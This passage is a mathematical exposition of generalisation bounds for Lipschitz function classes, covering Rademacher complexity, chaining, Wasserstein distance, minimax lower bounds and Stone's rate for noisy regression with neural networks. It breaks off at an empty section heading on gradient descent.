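Covering the Lipschitz class with a single list of functions gives a slack that falls like $N^{-1/(d+2)}$. The best possible rates are faster: $N^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ in two, and $N^{-1/d}$ in three or more. In ten dimensions, halving the slack at the best rate takes about 1,000 times as many samples, rather than about 4,000. These rates can be proved by measuring either how well Lipschitz functions can match random signs or how far a sample lies from the distribution that produced it, and von Luxburg and Bousquet use both methods.

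### The typical gap and its fluctuations

Let $\Phi$ be the largest gap in the class,

$$\Phi = \sup_{f}\big[R(f) - \hat R(f)\big],$$

where sup denotes the largest value, or the limit if no function reaches it. A slack works for every function in the class if it is at least $\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ depends on the sample, we need to know its average size and how much it varies from one sample to another.

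McDiarmid's inequality takes care of the variation. It extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other quantities that depend on N independent samples. If replacing any one sample changes the quantity by at most $c$, then the quantity exceeds its expectation by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/(Nc^2)}$. With a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one sample changes every training error by at most $1/N$, so it changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/N$ too. Setting $c = 1/N$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

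$$\Phi \le \mathbb{E}[\Phi] + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The last term is the same as Hoeffding's slack for a single function fixed in advance, and it contains neither $d$ nor $L$. With 60,000 samples it is 0.005 for $\delta = 0.05$, and only 0.011 for a $\delta$ of one in a million. Nearly every sample therefore has about the same $\Phi$, and the slack is large in high dimensions because $\mathbb{E}[\Phi]$ is large, not because the bound has to allow for unlucky samples.

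### Matching random signs

The definition of $\Phi$ involves the unknown distribution $P$. A step called symmetrisation replaces $P$ with a second, imaginary sample of N pairs $(x_i', y_i')$. The expected error $R(f)$ is the expectation of the average loss on this second sample. Taking that expectation after the supremum instead of before can only increase the result, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi] \le \mathbb{E}\,\sup_f \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[\ell(f(x_i'),y_i') - \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big].$$

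Both samples come from $P$, so exchanging the $i$-th pair of one with the $i$-th pair of the other leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The exchange reverses the sign of the $i$-th term. We can therefore toss a coin for each $i$ and multiply the term by the result, $\sigma_i = \pm 1$. Splitting the sum in two then gives $\mathbb{E}[\Phi] \le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N$ of the class of losses, where

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal G) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

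is the Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$. It measures how well functions in the class can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is 0 if the class has only one member, and 1 if the class can reproduce every pattern of signs, as memorising classifiers can. Lipschitz functions can also reproduce every pattern if all the samples are at least $2/L$ apart.

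We would like to work with the functions $f$ instead of their losses. Talagrand's contraction lemma allows this for scalar predictions: a loss with Lipschitz constant $K$ multiplies the complexity by at most $K$. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) uses it in the same way for networks that classify graphs. The proof replaces the loss on one sample at a time. Let $\varphi(f(x_1))$ be the loss on the first sample, and let $A(f)$ be the signed sum over the others. Averaging over $\sigma_1 = \pm1$ gives

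$$\tfrac12\sup_f\big[A(f)+\varphi(f(x_1))\big] + \tfrac12\sup_g\big[A(g)-\varphi(g(x_1))\big] \le \tfrac12\sup_{f,g}\big[A(f)+A(g)+K|f(x_1)-g(x_1)|\big].$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so we may assume that $f(x_1)\ge g(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. The right-hand side is then the average over $\sigma_1$ of $\sup_f[A(f)+\sigma_1 K f(x_1)]$. This replaces the loss on the first sample with $K$ times the prediction, which removes the label that was part of $\varphi$. Repeating this step for the other samples removes all the labels.

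Combining the three steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2K\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Von Luxburg and Bousquet prove a bound of this form for the ramp loss with margin 1. For 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, their last term, $\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)/N}$, is 0.054, compared with 0.012 in the version above.

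### Covering at every scale

The union bound over a single list was wasteful because it treated the functions as unrelated and allowed for a full-size deviation of each one separately. Neighbouring functions on a fine list differ by only about $\varepsilon$ at every input. The difference between their gaps is an average of numbers of size $\varepsilon$, so it is typically only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$.

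The remedy, called chaining, is to use many lists. In its usual form it is due to Dudley. Take functions with values between 0 and 1, and make lists with accuracies $\varepsilon_k = 2^{-k}$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, m$. The first list needs only the zero function. Let $f_k$ be the function on the $k$-th list closest to $f$, and write

$$f = f_0 + (f_1 - f_0) + (f_2 - f_1) + \dots + (f_m - f_{m-1}) + (f - f_m).$$

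Each correction $f_k - f_{k-1}$ has size at most $\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_{k-1} = 3\varepsilon_k$. If the $k$-th list has $M_k$ members, there are at most $M_k^2$ possible corrections. We also need a standard fact about finite classes: for $M$ functions of size at most $a$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $a\sqrt{2\log M/N}$. Adding up the levels gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F) \le \varepsilon_m + 6\sum_{k=1}^m \varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{\log M_k}{N}}.$$

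The square root now has a factor $\varepsilon_k$ in front of it, which it lacked with a single list. There are still enormously many fine corrections, but each can add only a small amount to the gap.

For the Lipschitz class, $\log M_k$ is of order $(L/\varepsilon_k)^d$, so the $k$-th term is of order $L^{d/2}\varepsilon_k^{1-d/2}/\sqrt N$. In one dimension the terms shrink as the lists become finer, so the coarse levels dominate and the total is of order $\sqrt{L/N}$. In two dimensions every level contributes about $L/\sqrt N$, and at most about $\log N$ levels are useful, so the total is at most of order $L\log N/\sqrt N$.

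In three or more dimensions the terms grow, so the finest level dominates. Its contribution is as large as the remaining error $\varepsilon_m$ when

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{L^{d/2}\varepsilon_m^{1-d/2}}{\sqrt N}, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon_m = L\,N^{-1/d}.$$

A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ varies by about $LN^{-1/d}$ across a cell of side $N^{-1/d}$, which contains one sample on average. Chaining can refine the approximation down to cells of about this size, whereas with the single list the refinement had to stop at much larger cells.

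Von Luxburg and Bousquet replace the sum with an integral and prove, for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{Rad}_N(\mathcal F) \le 2\varepsilon + \frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt N}\int_{\varepsilon/4}^{\infty}\sqrt{\log M(u)}\;du,$$

where $M(u)$ is the covering number of the class at accuracy $u$. Their inputs don't have to be lists of numbers. They can come from any space with a notion of distance, provided that finitely many balls of any given radius cover it. The paper's examples of such distances include the edit distance between strings.

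In this general setting, the number of balls needed to cover the inputs determines the number of functions needed to cover the class. Connected spaces again need fewer functions. For the unit cube with $d \ge 3$, setting $\varepsilon = N^{-1/d}$ in the integral bound gives a complexity of order $N^{-1/d}$.

### The distance between a sample and its distribution

The other proof uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. The idea dates from 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, *Statistical Optimal Transport*, 2024). Suppose $P$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and 60% of a sample falls at 0. Then a tenth of the mass has to move a distance of 1, so $W_1$ between $P$ and the sample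 is 0.1.

Assume for now that all labels are equal and that $K = 1$. The loss is then a function $h$ of the input alone, with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Let $P_N$ be the distribution that puts mass $1/N$ on each training input. A transport plan pairs mass at a point $x$ under $P$ with mass at a point $x'$ under $P_N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)-h(x')\big] \le L\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

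For the cheapest plan, the right-hand side is $L\,W_1(P,P_N)$. According to a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, some Lipschitz function attains this limit. The largest gap is therefore

$$\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(h)\le L}\Big[\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x_i)\Big] = L\;W_1(P,P_N).$$

In the example with 0 and 1, the function $h(x) = Lx$ attains it. Its expectation is $0.5L$ and its sample average is $0.4L$.

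Because this is an equality, bounding the gap over the Lipschitz class is the same problem as finding how quickly a sample approaches its distribution in $W_1$. If we also restrict the functions to values between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is only an upper bound, and it can be loose for large $L$. In one dimension it gives $L/\sqrt N$, while chaining gives $\sqrt{L/N}$.

To bound $W_1$ from above, it is enough to describe a reasonably cheap transport plan. Chewi and colleagues divide the unit cube into $2^{dj}$ smaller cubes of side $2^{-j}$, for each $j$ up to some $J$. They first match as much mass as possible within the smallest cubes, then match what is left within cubes twice as wide, and so on. If a cube has probability $p$, the fraction of the sample inside it typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p/N}$. Over all the cubes of side $2^{-j}$, these differences add up to at most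 about $\sqrt{2^{dj}/N}$. Moving the surplus costs a distance of about $\sqrt d\,2^{-j}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P,P_N) \lesssim \sqrt d\,\Big(2^{-J} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} 2^{-j}\sqrt{\frac{2^{dj}}{N}}\Big),$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. With $2^{-j}$ in the role of $\varepsilon_k$, this is the same sum as in chaining, and it leads to the same rates. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, likewise note that comparing distributions at all scales does better than a covering of fixed diameter. Their theorem also covers distributions on an unbounded domain, provided that very distant inputs are rare enough.

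In two dimensions, both methods give $\log N/\sqrt N$, which is slightly too large. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed in 1984 that the correct rate is $\sqrt{\log N/N}$. For 10,000 samples, the two expressions are 0.092 and 0.030, ignoring constants. The proofs overestimate the gap because they add up the contributions of all scales as if one function could make the largest possible contribution at every scale at once.

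Chewi and colleagues present a proof by Bobkov and Ledoux that avoids this. It decomposes a Lipschitz function into waves of different frequencies. The function's average squared slope cannot exceed $L^2$, and this limit applies to all the waves combined, so the contributions of the scales add in squares. About $\log N$ scales each contribute about $L^2/N$ to the squared total, so the total is $L\sqrt{\log N/N}$. *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure* (Divol, 2021) uses Fourier analysis to obtain all three rates for densities that lie between two positive constants, on a cube with opposite faces joined.

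Von Luxburg and Bousquet reach the correct two-dimensional rate by comparing two samples of size N. The largest difference between the two sample averages of a Lipschitz function is 1/N times the smallest total distance achievable by pairing the points of one sample with those of the other. This let them use existing results on random matchings, which show that $N^{1/d}$ times the expected difference converges to a positive constant when $d\ge3$.

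*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit constants for $W_1$, so we can compare the new slack with the old one. The table gives the number of samples needed for a slack of 0.1 on the unit cube, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and all labels equal. The figures for a single list are the same as before, since that argument does not use the labels.

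| Input dimension | Single list | All scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 thousand | 1,300 |
| 2 | 700 thousand | 16 thousand |
| 3 | 66 million | 290 thousand |
| 5 | 650 billion | 220 million |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |

The improvement is large in every row, and in three dimensions it makes the guarantee affordable. In ten dimensions it still doesn't.

### Why no proof can do better

Could a cleverer argument improve on $N^{-1/d}$? For the whole Lipschitz class it cannot, because the class contains a function whose gap is that large. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube and let every label be 0. Once the training inputs are known, define

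$$f(x) = L\,\min_i \|x - x_i\|,$$

which is $L$ times the distance to the nearest training input. Moving $x$ by some distance changes the distance to the nearest training input by at most as much, so $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$. It equals 0 at every training input and has zero training error. Under the absolute loss, its expected error is $L$ times the average distance from a new input to the nearest training input.

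A volume argument shows that this distance can't be small. Let $V_d$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1. The N balls of radius $r$ around the training inputs have a total volume of at most $N V_d r^d$, so a new input lands within $r$ of a training input with at most that probability. The average distance is the integral over $r$ of the probability of landing further away than $r$. Integrating up to $r_0 = (N V_d)^{-1/d}$, where the total volume reaches 1, gives

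$$\mathbb{E}\,\min_i\|x-x_i\| \ge \int_0^{r_0}\big(1-NV_d r^d\big)\,dr = \frac{d}{d+1}\,(N V_d)^{-1/d}.$$

The expected error of $f$ is therefore at least of order $L\,N^{-1/d}$. For $L = 1$ and 60,000 samples, it is at least 0.012 in three dimensions and 0.28 in ten. This holds for every sample, so a smaller slack would always fail. Chewi and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for any $N$ points in the cube, which they credit to Dudley in 1969, so spacing the training inputs as evenly as possible would not improve the rate.

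Suppose the inputs have 784 dimensions, $L = 1$, and the function is capped at 1 to keep the loss between 0 and 1. The probability that a new input lands within a distance of 1 of any of 60,000 training inputs is less than $10^{-600}$. The capped function has zero training error and an expected error of almost exactly 1, so every valid bound for this class and distribution is vacuous.

In one dimension, the distance to the nearest sample is only of order $1/N$, so we need a different example. Fournier and Guillin use the distribution with half its mass at each of two points. The fraction of the sample at one of them differs from 1/2 by about $0.4/\sqrt N$ on average, which gives a gap of order $N^{-1/2}$ for a function that rises from one point to the other. The gap has the same order whenever the inputs form two separate groups, however smooth the distribution is within each group. In two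 dimensions, the uniform distribution on a square attains the rate $\sqrt{\log N/N}$.

Replacing the raw sample with a better estimate of the distribution, such as a smoothed version of the sample, helps if the distribution has a smooth density, but not in general. Chewi and colleagues show that for $d \ge 3$ and $N \ge 8$, every method of estimating a distribution from $N$ samples has an expected $W_1$ error of at least $(2N)^{-1/d}/16$ for some distribution on the unit cube. By duality, the $W_1$ error equals the largest error in the expectation of any 1-Lipschitz function, so the same lower bound applies to that error.

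A smaller class of functions can have a faster rate. Von Luxburg and Bousquet consider weighted sums of distances to fixed points,

$$f(x) = a_1\|x-p_1\| + a_2\|x-p_2\| + \dots, \qquad |a_1|+|a_2|+\dots\le L.$$

These functions also have Lipschitz constant at most $L$, but their Rademacher complexity falls like $N^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. A function in this class best matches a given set of random signs by putting all its weight on a single point $p$, so the relevant functions have only $d$ adjustable coordinates, and $d$ affects the constant but not the exponent. The nearest-sample function is not in this class, since it takes the minimum of many distances instead of a weighted sum. The class has a faster rate because it is less flexible, and it may not achieve a low training error.

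### What the rate means for sample sizes

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input has 784 coordinates. The next table shows $N^{-1/d}$ for a sample of this size at three values of the dimension $d$.

| Input dimension | $N^{-1/d}$ for N = 60,000 | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1,024 times as many |
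| 784 | 0.99 | about $10^{236}$ times as many |

Halving $N^{-1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as many samples. Values of $N^{-1/d}$ are easiest to interpret as fractions of the domain's diameter $B$. On the unit cube, $W_1$ is of order $\sqrt d\,N^{-1/d}$, and Chewi and colleagues show that the factor $\sqrt d$ is necessary. This factor is the cube's diameter, so the slack is of order $LB\,N^{-1/d}$. We know without any data that a function in the class varies by at most $LB$. In 784 dimensions, 60,000 samples reduce this limit by about 1%, and the constant in front can easily cancel that gain.

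Fournier's constants determine how many samples it takes for the bound to improve on the trivial one. If we measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, the unit cube has diameter 1, so $W_1$ cannot exceed 1. In nine dimensions Fournier's bound is $1.82\,N^{-1/9}$, which falls below 1 after about 220 samples. In 100 dimensions it takes more than $10^{29}$ samples, and in 500 dimensions about $10^{150}$. Real images do not fill the cube, and *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate can be much faster for data on a set of lower dimension.

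### When labels add to the dimension

So far, the transport argument has assumed that all labels are equal. The obvious way to include varying labels is to treat each pair $(x, y)$ as a single point with $d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}$ coordinates. Nguwi and Privault do this for two-layer networks. With a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in both the prediction and the label, the loss as a function of the pair has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt{1+L^2}$, and duality gives

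$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)| \le \sqrt{1+L^2}\;W_1(P,P_N),$$

where both distributions are now over pairs. The Wasserstein distance between them falls like $N^{-1/(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})}$ when there are at least five coordinates in total, which is the case that the paper treats.

The output dimension appears in the exponent because the dual form of $W_1$ takes a supremum over every Lipschitz function of the pair $(x, y)$. Most of these functions are not losses of any predictor. For instance, the distance from $(x, y)$ to the nearest training pair does not have the form $|f(x) - y|$, yet the bound on $W_1$ has to cover it. The contraction lemma removes the labels before we count any functions, which leaves only the complexity of functions of $x$, so for a scalar prediction the rate is $N^{-1/d_{\text{in}}}$ for $d_{\text{in}} \ge 3$. With three input coordinates, one output and 60,000 samples,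 this improves the rate from $N^{-1/4} \approx 0.064$ to $N^{-1/3} \approx 0.026$. Contraction also requires less of the loss, which only has to be Lipschitz in the prediction.

The scalar lemma doesn't apply to networks with several outputs. Luo and colleagues instead use Maurer's version for vector predictions, which gives every output on every sample its own random sign. The resulting complexity is at most $\sqrt2\,K$ times the sum of the complexities of the individual outputs. Ten outputs can therefore make the slack about 14 times as large as it is with one, but they do not change the exponent.

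On a held-out test set, where Nguwi and Privault's rate does not depend on the dimension, the average size of the gap is at most

$$(1+C)\,\frac{2}{\sqrt N}.$$

$C$ bounds the expected product of the sizes of the two weight matrices. One can compute it before training from the initialisation, the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty on large weights.

Their simulations test this $N^{-1/2}$ rate. The inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions, the labels are noisy linear functions of the input clipped to $[-1, 1]$, and the network has 1,000 hidden units. They ran the experiment 20 times for each sample size from 250 to 5,000. On a log-log plot, the average gap falls with a slope of −0.51 when only the first layer is trainable and −0.54 when both layers are. Both 95% confidence intervals include −0.5. These slopes agree with the theory, but ordinary averaging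 over independent test samples would give the same slope for almost any network.

With 5,000 samples and the paper's settings, the bound is about 0.40 when the second layer is frozen. When both layers train, $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 13,000 for labels between −1 and 1. The paper acknowledges that the constants can be quite large.

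They did not simulate the dimension-dependent bound, which they describe as not sharp. With 100 input coordinates and one output, it falls like $N^{-1/101}$, so going from 250 to 5,000 samples would lower it by only 3%, whereas $N^{-1/2}$ would fall by 78%.

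## Guarantees when the target function is Lipschitz

The uniform bounds hold for any labels, including random ones. If the labels come from a target function $f^*$ with Lipschitz constant $L^*$, either exactly or with random noise added, a guarantee can also bound how far the network is from $f^*$. Without noise, it can bound this error at every individual input.

### Gap, distance and excess error

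Let $f^*(x)$ be the average label at input $x$. Papers in this area bound two quantities besides the generalisation gap. The distance, or estimation error, measures how far $f$ is from $f^*$ on average. The excess error is the expected error of $f$ minus the lowest expected error that any predictor, Lipschitz or not, could have.

For the squared loss, the excess error equals the mean squared distance. To see this, write $f(x) - y$ as $(f(x) - f^*(x)) + (f^*(x) - y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because labels at a given $x$ are as far above $f^*(x)$ as below it on average, so

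$$R(f) = R(f^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big].$$

*On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (Kohler, 2025) starts from this identity and calls the last term the $L_2$ error.

For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $f^*(x) = x$, and let each label be $x + 0.5$ or $x - 0.5$, chosen by a fair coin toss. The table gives approximate values under the squared loss for a large sample.

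| Predictor | Training error | Expected error | Gap | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target, $f^*(x) = x$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The constant 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The label of the nearest sample | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The constant function has no generalisation gap but differs from the target function. The nearest-label rule has the lowest training error and the highest expected error. Excess error matches distance from $f^*$ only under the squared loss. Under the absolute loss, this noise gives every function within 0.5 of $f^*$ an expected error of 0.5, so the constant 1/2 has no excess error even though it is 0.25 away from $f^*$ on average.

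### The nearest-sample argument

Without noise, $y_i = f^*(x_i)$. Take a new input $x$ and let $x_i$ be the training input nearest to it. Going from $f(x)$ to $f(x_i)$, then to $f^*(x_i)$, then to $f^*(x)$ gives

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le |f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + (L+L^*)\,\|x-x_i\|.$$

The error at a new input is at most the error at the nearest training input plus $L+L^*$ times the distance between the two inputs. If the network fits every label exactly, the first term is zero, so the average error is at most $L+L^*$ times the average distance to the nearest training input.

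That distance falls like $N^{-1/d}$ for every distribution on the unit cube with $d\ge2$. Cut the cube into $s^d$ equal cells. If some sample shares a cell with $x$, the nearest sample is within $\sqrt d/s$. A cell of probability $p$ contains $x$ but no sample with probability $p(1-p)^N$, which never exceeds $1/(eN)$. The distance is therefore more than $\sqrt d/s$ with probability at most $s^d/(eN)$. To cover a given distance $r$, take the smallest whole number $s$ that is at least $\sqrt d/r$. This $s$ is at most $2\sqrt d/r$, so with $r_0 = 2\sqrt d\,N^{-1/d}$ the probability is at most $(r_0/r)^d/e$. Integrating over $r$ gives

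$$\mathbb{E}\min_i\|x-x_i\| \le r_0 + \int_{r_0}^{\infty}\frac1e\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{d}dr = \Big(1+\frac{1}{e(d-1)}\Big)\,2\sqrt d\;N^{-1/d}.$$

With 60,000 samples in three dimensions, this is 0.105. For uniform inputs the actual average distance is about 0.014, so a network with $L = L^* = 1$ that fits the samples exactly has an average error of at most about 0.03. In ten dimensions the average distance is at least 0.28 for uniform inputs, so the error bound is at least 0.55.

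The counterexample with zero labels fits exactly and has an error of order $L N^{-1/d}$, so exact fit and a known $L$ cannot guarantee a faster rate. Other methods do not improve the exponent either. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), the best possible noiseless rate for a target of smoothness $\beta$ is $N^{-\beta/d}$, and a Lipschitz target has $\beta = 1$. That rate requires a sufficiently regular input distribution. Without that regularity, no method can beat $1/N$ in general, however smooth the target is, because a small region of probability $1/N$ receives no sample about 37% of the time, and the data then contain no information about the target there.

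In one dimension the nearest-sample bound is of order $\log N/N$, much smaller than the uniform gap of $N^{-1/2}$. Requiring an exact fit excludes most of the functions that the uniform bound covers.

### Small but non-zero training error

Trained networks rarely fit every label exactly. The nearest-sample argument still applies, but it weights each training error by the share of new inputs nearest to that sample, whereas the training average weights all errors equally. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the samples lie at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The sample at 0.9 is the nearest one for 45% of new inputs. If the network is off by 0.3 there and exact at the other two, the average training error is 0.1, but the nearest-sample bound is $0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.135$ plus the distance term. A low average training error therefore does not ensure a low bound, because the errors may occur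 at isolated samples that are nearest to many new inputs.

Wasserstein duality restores equal weights. The function $|f-f^*|$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L+L^*$, so

$$\mathbb{E}|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| + (L+L^*)\,W_1(P,P_N).$$

A transport plan sends exactly $1/N$ of the probability to each sample, even when some of that probability lies closer to another sample. The average travel distance is therefore at least the average distance to the nearest sample, and in one dimension it can be much larger. In three or more dimensions, both averages are at most of order $N^{-1/d}$.

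The inequality holds for all values of $L$ at once, so $L$ does not have to be fixed before training. By McDiarmid's inequality, $W_1$ exceeds its expectation by more than $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ with probability at most $\delta$, where $B$ is the diameter of the domain. In three dimensions, 290,000 samples gave a slack of 0.1 for $L = 1$ and constant labels, and this doubles to about 0.2 when $L = L^* = 1$.

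The uniform bound for arbitrary labels covers this case without using $L^*$, since the expected error under the absolute loss is the average distance to $f^*$. With arbitrary labels, there may be no function with both a small $L$ and a small training error, but with Lipschitz labels $f^*$ is one.

### Worst-case bounds from dense samples

The nearest-sample inequality holds at each input separately, so a dense enough sample bounds the largest error over the whole domain. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use this to learn how physical systems move. The input is the state of a system, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm, and the label is the rate at which the state changes, which they estimate from recorded trajectories. If each label is within $c$ of the truth, and balls of radius $r_i$ around the training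 inputs cover the domain, then

$$\max_x\|f(x)-f^*(x)\| \le c+\max_i\big[(L+L^*)\,r_i+\|f(x_i)-y_i\|\big].$$

To compute a bound, an algorithm divides the domain into small cubes and finds training points in or near each one. For each of these points, it adds the network's error there to $L+L^*$ times the distance from the point to the farthest corner of the cube, and it keeps the smallest total for each cube. The bound is the largest of these totals over all the cubes. The algorithm treats the estimated labels as exact, so it leaves out $c$.

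Wei and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks whose design caps the Lipschitz constant. The table gives averages over four training runs, with the ordinary network before the slash and the capped one after it.

| System | Upper bound on L | Bound on worst error | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 18.91 / 2.01 | 2.36 / 0.51 | 0.00541 / 0.00540 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 5.27 / 4.02 | 1.10 / 0.90 | 0.00268 / 0.00267 |
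| Two-link robot arm | 15.18 / 2.55 | 4.11 / 0.83 | 0.00268 / 0.00268 |

The two kinds of network predict almost equally well on test data, but their guarantees differ because the upper bounds on $L$ differ. Even the better guarantees are loose. For the linear system, the root-mean-square test error is about 0.07, while the bound on the worst error is 0.51.

The difference grows when the network simulates a trajectory, because each error shifts the starting state of the next step. If the error never exceeds $a$, the simulated and true trajectories are at most $(a/L)(e^{Lt}-1)$ apart after time $t$. For the linear system, this bound after one second is 1.6 for the capped network and about 20 million for the ordinary one.

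The worst-case bound doesn't require independent samples, which is convenient here because neighbouring points on a trajectory are strongly dependent. It also remains valid if the network later receives inputs from a different distribution on the same domain. But it needs samples throughout the domain and a known $L^*$. The samples only give a lower limit on $L^*$, since the target could have a narrow spike between them. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) similarly assumes known constants, and defines the uncertainty at a test input as the loss under the worst target that those constants allow.

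The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. For $L = L^* = 1$, a worst-case error of 0.1 requires a sample within 0.05 of every input. Comparing volumes shows that this takes at least 127 samples on the unit square, 1,900 on the three-dimensional cube and 4 trillion in ten dimensions. Random sampling leaves gaps, so it requires even more.

### Noisy labels and Stone's rate

Now let $y = f^*(x)+\text{noise}$, where the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A single label no longer reveals $f^*(x_i)$, so a method has to average over neighbouring samples. Stone proved in 1982 that the best achievable mean squared distance to a Lipschitz target is of order

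$$N^{-2/(d+2)}.$$

This rate is minimax, meaning that some method achieves it for every target with a given $L^*$ and no method achieves a faster rate for all of them. Some papers state its square root instead. For example, *Kriging prediction with isotropic Matérn correlations* (2019) gives a formula that becomes $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for Lipschitz targets, and notes that noise makes this rate slower than those for noise-free interpolation.

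No method can do better, because noise can hide small bumps in $f^*$. Suppose the cube is divided into cells of side $h$, and $f^*$ has a bump in each cell, either up or down, with height about $L^*h$. Each cell contains about $Nh^d$ samples, from which the average there can be estimated to within about $\sigma/\sqrt{Nh^d}$. If the bump is smaller than that, no method can reliably tell whether it goes up or down. The largest bumps for which this happens have $h^{d+2}$ of order $\sigma^2/(L^{*2}N)$, so their squared height is of order $N^{-2/(d+2)}$.

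With 60,000 samples, $N^{-2/(d+2)}$ is 0.012 in three dimensions and 0.16 in ten. The uniform gap bound shrinks more slowly, at the rate $N^{-1/d}$, which is 0.026 in three dimensions and 0.33 in ten. Both rates are the best possible, and they don't conflict because they concern different quantities.

A finite list of functions shows where the difference comes from. Let the list contain $M$ functions, with one of them within $\varepsilon$ of $f^*$, and choose the one with the lowest squared training error. To compare a candidate $g$ with $f^*$, look at the difference between their losses on one sample,

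$$(g(x)-y)^2-(f^*(x)-y)^2 = (g(x)-f^*(x))^2-2\,(g(x)-f^*(x))\,(y-f^*(x)).$$

If $D$ is the root-mean-square distance between $g$ and $f^*$, this difference has mean $D^2$ and a typical size of order $D$. Its average over $N$ samples fluctuates by about $D/\sqrt N$, or $D\sqrt{\log M/N}$ for the most extreme of the $M$ functions. A function can beat $f^*$ by luck only if this fluctuation is at least as large as $D^2$, which requires $D^2$ to be at most of order $\log M/N$. Since the list only approximates $f^*$, the squared distance of the chosen function is of order

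$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{\log M}{N}.$$

The corresponding gap bound was $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\log M/N}$, and both terms are now squared. The best $\varepsilon$ is still $L^{*\,d/(d+2)}N^{-1/(d+2)}$, and squaring it gives Stone's rate.

The comparison works better than the gap bound because the noise affects both $g$ and $f^*$, and most of its effect cancels when $g$ is close to $f^*$. The comparison also concerns only the function that the method selects, whereas the uniform gap bound must also cover functions that take the right value at each sample and are wrong everywhere else.

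Stone's rate describes what a good method achieves on average, with a constant that depends on the unknown $L^*$ and on the noise, so it does not certify a particular trained network. The gap bound instead adds a slack to a measurable training error.

### Networks that reach the rate in principle

Several papers prove that neural networks can reach Stone's rate if training finds the network with the lowest squared training error in a suitable class. Their results cover targets of any smoothness $p$, where $p = 1$ means Lipschitz, $p = 2$ means the slopes are Lipschitz too, and so on. The minimax rate for smoothness $p$ is $N^{-2p/(2p+d)}$.

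González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, reach this rate up to logarithmic factors with networks whose activation sorts pairs of numbers. For Lipschitz targets, all networks in the class can share one Lipschitz bound that does not grow with $N$. The number of weights grows only like $N^{d/(d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 60,000 samples in three dimensions this is about 700, too few to place a separate dip at every sample. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) removes the logarithmic loss for networks of depth 19 with a specially designed activation, even when each weight is stored in two bits.

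For the more common ReLU networks, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise an upper bound on $L$ computed from the weights in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. Their estimator has a bounded expected Lipschitz constant and reaches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor, but only when the target's smoothness $p$ exceeds $d/2+1$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, $p$ must exceed 6, so the theorem does not cover targets that are merely Lipschitz.

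None of these results shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the required network. González-Sanz and colleagues describe this as a gap in the wider literature.

### What gradient descent provably achieves

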